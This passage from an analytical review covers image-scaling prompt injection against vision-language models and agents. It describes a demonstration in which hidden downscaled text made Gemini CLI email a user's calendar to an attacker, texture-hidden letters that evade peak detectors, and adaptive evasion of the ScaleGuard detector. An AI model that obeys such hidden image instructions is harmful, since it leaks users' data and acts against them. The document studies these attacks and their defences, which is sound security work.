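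Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes such an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user uploads a picture that looks harmless. When the software shrinks it, a written instruction appears in the smaller version, which the user never sees. In the demonstration, the model followed the instruction and emailed the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects AI models to other applications.

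The theft needed a second weakness. The Zapier configuration in the demonstration approved every action without asking the user.

Trail of Bits, a security company, also attacked Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's tool for developers) and the AI agent Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large image while the model received the small one. The company reported no success rates and tested no detectors.

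These images should look like ordinary image-scaling attacks to a detector. The attacker works out which scaler a product uses, then brightens the pixels it weights most heavily, mainly in dark areas. These changes are large and mostly in the same direction, so they add up in the Fourier spectrum.

Suppose a nearest-neighbour scaler shrinks a picture from 896 pixels to 224, revealing a hidden message whose red background covers a quarter of the smaller picture and is 100 grey levels brighter than the dark area it replaces. The changes in the red channel add up to about 1.25 million at the centre of each peak in the frequency spectrum, about 280 times the typical noise coefficient in the earlier example. Quiring, Müller and Rieck's peak detectors should find these peaks easily if the defender knows the size of the shrunken picture, but nobody seems to have tested them on pictures of this kind.

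### How far to trust Chameleon's 87 to 91%

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with an automated search that adds noise to a large picture, sends it to the model, scores the answer and adjusts the noise. One version, which keeps a change only if it raises the score, succeeded in 87 of 100 trials. The other, which combines promising candidates, succeeded in 91, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

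It is unclear whether these pictures contained readable instructions. The search starts from random noise, and its published description includes no step that adds letters to the picture. The number of successful injections also equals the number of changed decisions. Some or all of the pictures may therefore have misled the model as an ordinary adversarial perturbation would.

Other figures are hard to reconcile. The simpler search took an average of 23.4 rounds to succeed but used only 12.5 calls to the model per trial, even though each round needs a new answer from the model. Both counts are far below the thousands of queries per picture that Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz needed for their attack through the resize. The abstract also gives a success rate of 84.5%, which is lower than both rates in the results.

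Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but they did not show the pictures to people. Their distance measure implies a typical change of 18 to 22 grey levels, about the same as in Quiring, Müller and Rieck's whole-picture attacks. They used only 20 pictures and one model, so their results do not establish how often such attacks would work on other pictures or models. They suggest checking whether a picture's content stays the same at several scales, but they did not test this defence.

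### Letters hidden in texture

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, does test such a check, but on a different kind of image. The attacker uses an image generator to create a new scene rather than altering a photograph. The scene is full of texture, such as foliage or woven fabric, and its light and dark areas follow the shapes of letters. At full size the texture obscures the letters, but shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the letters readable.

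Suppose the strokes of a letter darken the scene by 20 grey levels, while the texture typically varies by 60 levels, independently from pixel to pixel. Averaging blocks of $r$ by $r$ pixels divides the texture's variation by $r$ but hardly affects a stroke wider than the block. The table compares this example with the success rates Zhao and colleagues measured.

| Size of shrunken picture | Scaling ratio | Stroke relative to texture (example) | Average success (measured) |
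|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.60% |
| 224 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 6.85% |
| 128 | 4 | 1.3 | 17.68% |
| 64 | 8 | 2.7 | 58.75% |

In the full-size picture, the stroke is a third as strong as the texture. The example explains why success rises as the picture gets smaller, but not the exact rates, because neighbouring pixels in real texture resemble each other and averaging removes the texture more slowly than in the example.

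The test used 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, made from 30 messages and 10 scenes. Zhao and colleagues asked each model to describe the picture and list any text it could see, once at full size and once after shrinking. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the answers with the hidden message without seeing the picture. An attack counted as successful only if the message appeared in the answer about the shrunken picture and not in the answer about the full-size one.

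At 64 pixels, the success rate was 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus-02-15, 60.33% for GPT-4o, 57.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.33% for Gemini-3-Flash. None of these models is among the newest. An existing public generator averaged 41.08% without Zhao and colleagues' additional training, so attackers can achieve much of the effect with little work.

These rates measure what models read when asked to look for text. They do not show that people would miss the letters, and squinting or stepping back averages out the texture as shrinking the image does.

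Few systems are likely to shrink a picture to 64 pixels, and Zhao and colleagues describe that size as a stress test. A classical image-scaling attack does not need such a small picture, because the attacker can place sharp text in a shrunken picture of any size if the scaler skips pixels.

### Why these pictures need no grid

A classical scaling attack leaves periodic peaks because it changes only the pixels that the scaler samples. The generated pictures have no such division between changed and unchanged pixels. Their letters consist of broad light and dark areas that remain visible after almost any method of averaging, so the attacker does not need to know the kernel or the alignment of the pixel grid.

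The letters lie mainly at low frequencies, near the centre of the Fourier spectrum, and Quiring, Müller and Rieck's peak detectors skip that region. Repairing the pixels that a scaler samples would not help either, because those pixels are consistent with their neighbours. Shrinking and re-enlarging the picture would remove fine texture, but the same happens to a harmless photograph of foliage, so the loss would not by itself indicate an attack.

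The generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, may still leave its own peaks because it builds a 512-pixel picture by enlarging a 64-by-64 internal grid. Any remnants of that grid would produce peaks at multiples of 64, where a detector would look for an attack on a system that shrinks pictures to 64 pixels. But harmless pictures from the same generator would have these peaks too, so the peaks would help identify the generator but not show whether a picture contains hidden instructions.

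A detector therefore has to compare the meaning of the picture at different sizes.

### Reading a message and obeying it

A model may read a hidden message without acting on it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two web agents, programs in which a VLM operates a browser. Each agent opened a page with one of the pictures at full size, some ordinary controls and ten controls belonging to the attacker.

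| | Gemini-3-Flash, baseline | Gemini-3-Flash, attack | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the hidden message | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Took an action the attacker wanted | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

With 300 cases, the last row corresponds to 12 harmful actions versus 7 for Gemini-3-Flash, and 11 versus 5 for GPT-4o. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The task also told the agents to look for hidden text, so agents doing ordinary work would probably notice it less often.

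*Render Before Reading* (2026) suggests that models may be less inclined to act on instructions they read in a picture because they learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text. The paper uses this as a defence by converting untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, which substantially reduced the success of prompt injection.

The rate for instructions in images can be much higher than about 4%. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added a visible line of text to the top of document images. The line told the model how to begin its answer rather than arguing against the user's request. With wording found by automated search, the images made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 issue a command chosen by the attacker in 47% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%.

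Such a line would hardly fit into Zhao and colleagues' shrunken pictures. If each letter takes six pixels including the gap, a 64-pixel row holds ten characters, so their messages are short, such as "CLICK DELETE". Shrinking the image less leaves room for longer messages but also keeps more of the texture that makes them hard to read.

### How ScaleGuard compares sizes

ScaleGuard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, runs before the picture reaches the model that it protects:

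1. It reads any text in the picture at 512 pixels.
2. It makes nine smaller versions, one for each combination of three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) and three kernels (area, bicubic and Lanczos), and reads the text in each.
3. It looks for text that appears in the smaller versions but not in the large one.
4. It rejects the picture if enough of the smaller versions agree on that text.

ScaleGuard uses one threshold for how similar two readings must be to agree and another for how many of the nine versions must support the same text. If the second threshold is four, ScaleGuard rejects a picture that appears to contain no text at full size but reads "CLICK DELETE", or something close to it, in five smaller versions. A picture of a shop sign passes because its text is already readable at full size. A picture of a textured wall should also pass, because any stray misreadings are likely to differ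 from version to version.

Feature squeezing also compares a model's outputs for several copies of a picture, but it measures changes in class probabilities. ScaleGuard compares the text read from each copy, so it ignores changes in the picture that do not produce a message.

Zhao and colleagues set both thresholds on 30 attack pictures and 30 clean ones, allowing a false positive rate of at most 5%, or one false alarm among the clean pictures. They then tested ScaleGuard on pictures with different backgrounds, keeping the thresholds fixed.

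| | Ordinary attack | Attack adapted for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Attack pictures tested | 70 | 40 |
| Successful without ScaleGuard | 43 (61.4%) | 17 (42.5%) |
| Successful with ScaleGuard | 17 (24.3%) | 6 (15.0%) |
| Clean pictures rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |

ScaleGuard stopped 26 of the 43 ordinary attacks that would have worked, or 60%. It raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4% based on the set of 70 pictures, or 7% based on the set of 40. The two sets should not be combined, because the backgrounds in the smaller one also appear in the larger one.

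The clean pictures were also matched to the attack pictures, so they do not represent everything that users upload. Coarse halftone prints and pictures made of many small photographs can contain lettering that is easier to read at smaller sizes, and ScaleGuard might reject them.

### What one round of adaptation can show

For the adapted attack, Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker access to the detector. They found eight successful pictures that ScaleGuard had missed, briefly trained the generator on them, and made new pictures with backgrounds not used in the training.

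The adaptation did not make successful attacks noticeably harder to detect. ScaleGuard stopped 11 of the 17 new attack pictures that worked, or 65%, about the same share as before. It rejected 27.5% of all the attack pictures, down from 40.0%, but fewer of the new pictures worked in the first place.

This shows that ScaleGuard does not fail at the first attempt to evade it, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who repeats the process many times or starts with more than eight examples. Repeated rounds weakened the detector in Bernard and colleagues' work on hidden messages. An attacker could also search directly for pictures whose text appears in too few of the nine versions to trigger a rejection.

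These tests used a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and counted partly recovered messages as successes. When a stricter judge required an exact match, the ordinary attack's success rate without ScaleGuard fell from 61.4% to 15.7%, and ScaleGuard reduced it to 5.7%. For the adapted attack, ScaleGuard reduced the rate from 17.5% to 7.5%, or from seven pictures to three, a difference too small to rule out chance.

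ScaleGuard is also likely to miss classical scaling attacks. A message made for one scaler and a target size of 224 pixels might not appear at 256, 128 or 64, and area averaging would suppress it at any size. Adding the exact picture the model receives to the comparison would help only if one version were enough to reject the image, since a vote could still discard the evidence. A peak detector would detect these attacks better, so a system exposed to both kinds of attack has reason to use both kinds of detector.

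Running ScaleGuard takes ten readings per picture. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay.

### Resizing and recompression as defences

Resizing an image can reveal or damage a hidden message. Three tests from 2026 gave very different results, depending on how the attack stored its instructions.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues halved the resolution of their pictures and enlarged them again, which blurs small print. Separately, they tried strong JPEG compression.

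Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack...*, tested an attack that puts no writing in the image. It changes pixel values by up to 16 grey levels to make older open models carry out a different task from the one the user requested. Their resizing defence changed the image's size at random and added a border.

Zhao and colleagues applied area resampling and JPEG compression to 100 of their generated pictures.

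| Attack and model | No defence | Resizing | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text, GPT-5.5 | 47% | 4% | 21% |
| Visible text, Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 25% | 24% |
| Visible text, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 57% | 65% |
| Perturbation, MiniGPT4-vicuna | 90.2% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| Perturbation, BLIP-2 | 96.1% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Letters in texture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68% | 67% | 69% |

Resizing and JPEG compression mainly remove fine detail. They disrupted the perturbation most, reduced the success of small print to varying degrees, and had no measurable effect on letters made of broad light and dark areas. A median filter and a light blur did not help against those letters either, and the attack succeeded 67% of the time with each.

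Area scaling is also of limited value as a defence against the generated pictures. Unlike classical scaling attacks, they do not depend on unequal pixel weights, so area scaling reveals their message.

These tests don't measure how well the defences would work against an attacker who prepared for them. Chen, Tsai and colleagues optimised their pictures only against undefended models, and larger letters would probably survive the blur better. Yang, Yang and colleagues made their perturbation robust to scaling, rotation, changes in brightness, blur and noise, but not to JPEG compression. This may be why JPEG was often the more effective of the two defences against it, and an attacker could try to make the perturbation robust to compression too.

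Reading the text separately worked better against visible instructions. Chen, Tsai and colleagues had another model extract the text, then passed it to the VLM between two warnings that the text was untrusted. This lowered the attack success rate to 21% for GPT-5.5, 6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a scaling attack, the other model would have to extract the text from the same shrunken image that the VLM receives.

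### What vendors changed

Trail of Bits advises against relying on a supposedly safer scaling algorithm. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them and, if a product does transform an image, showing users the exact version the model receives. It also recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Confirmation limits the damage most, because it works even if a detector misses the attack and the model follows the hidden instructions.

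Google argued that the attack required non-default settings, such as automatic approval of actions, according to the podcast Daily Security Review. AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of news coverage, also reports that Google did not consider the attack a vulnerability in the default configuration. Trail of Bits, however, describes automatic approval as part of the default configuration for Zapier's server. Both accounts can be true, since a user can weaken Gemini CLI's protection by installing another company's recommended settings.

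Two months before the demonstration, Google (2025) described several layers of protection against prompt injection in Gemini, including a notice to users when the system removes a response. No vendor seems to have announced a change to its resizing since the demonstration. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a later talk on the same attack, extends the warning to audio conversion and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.
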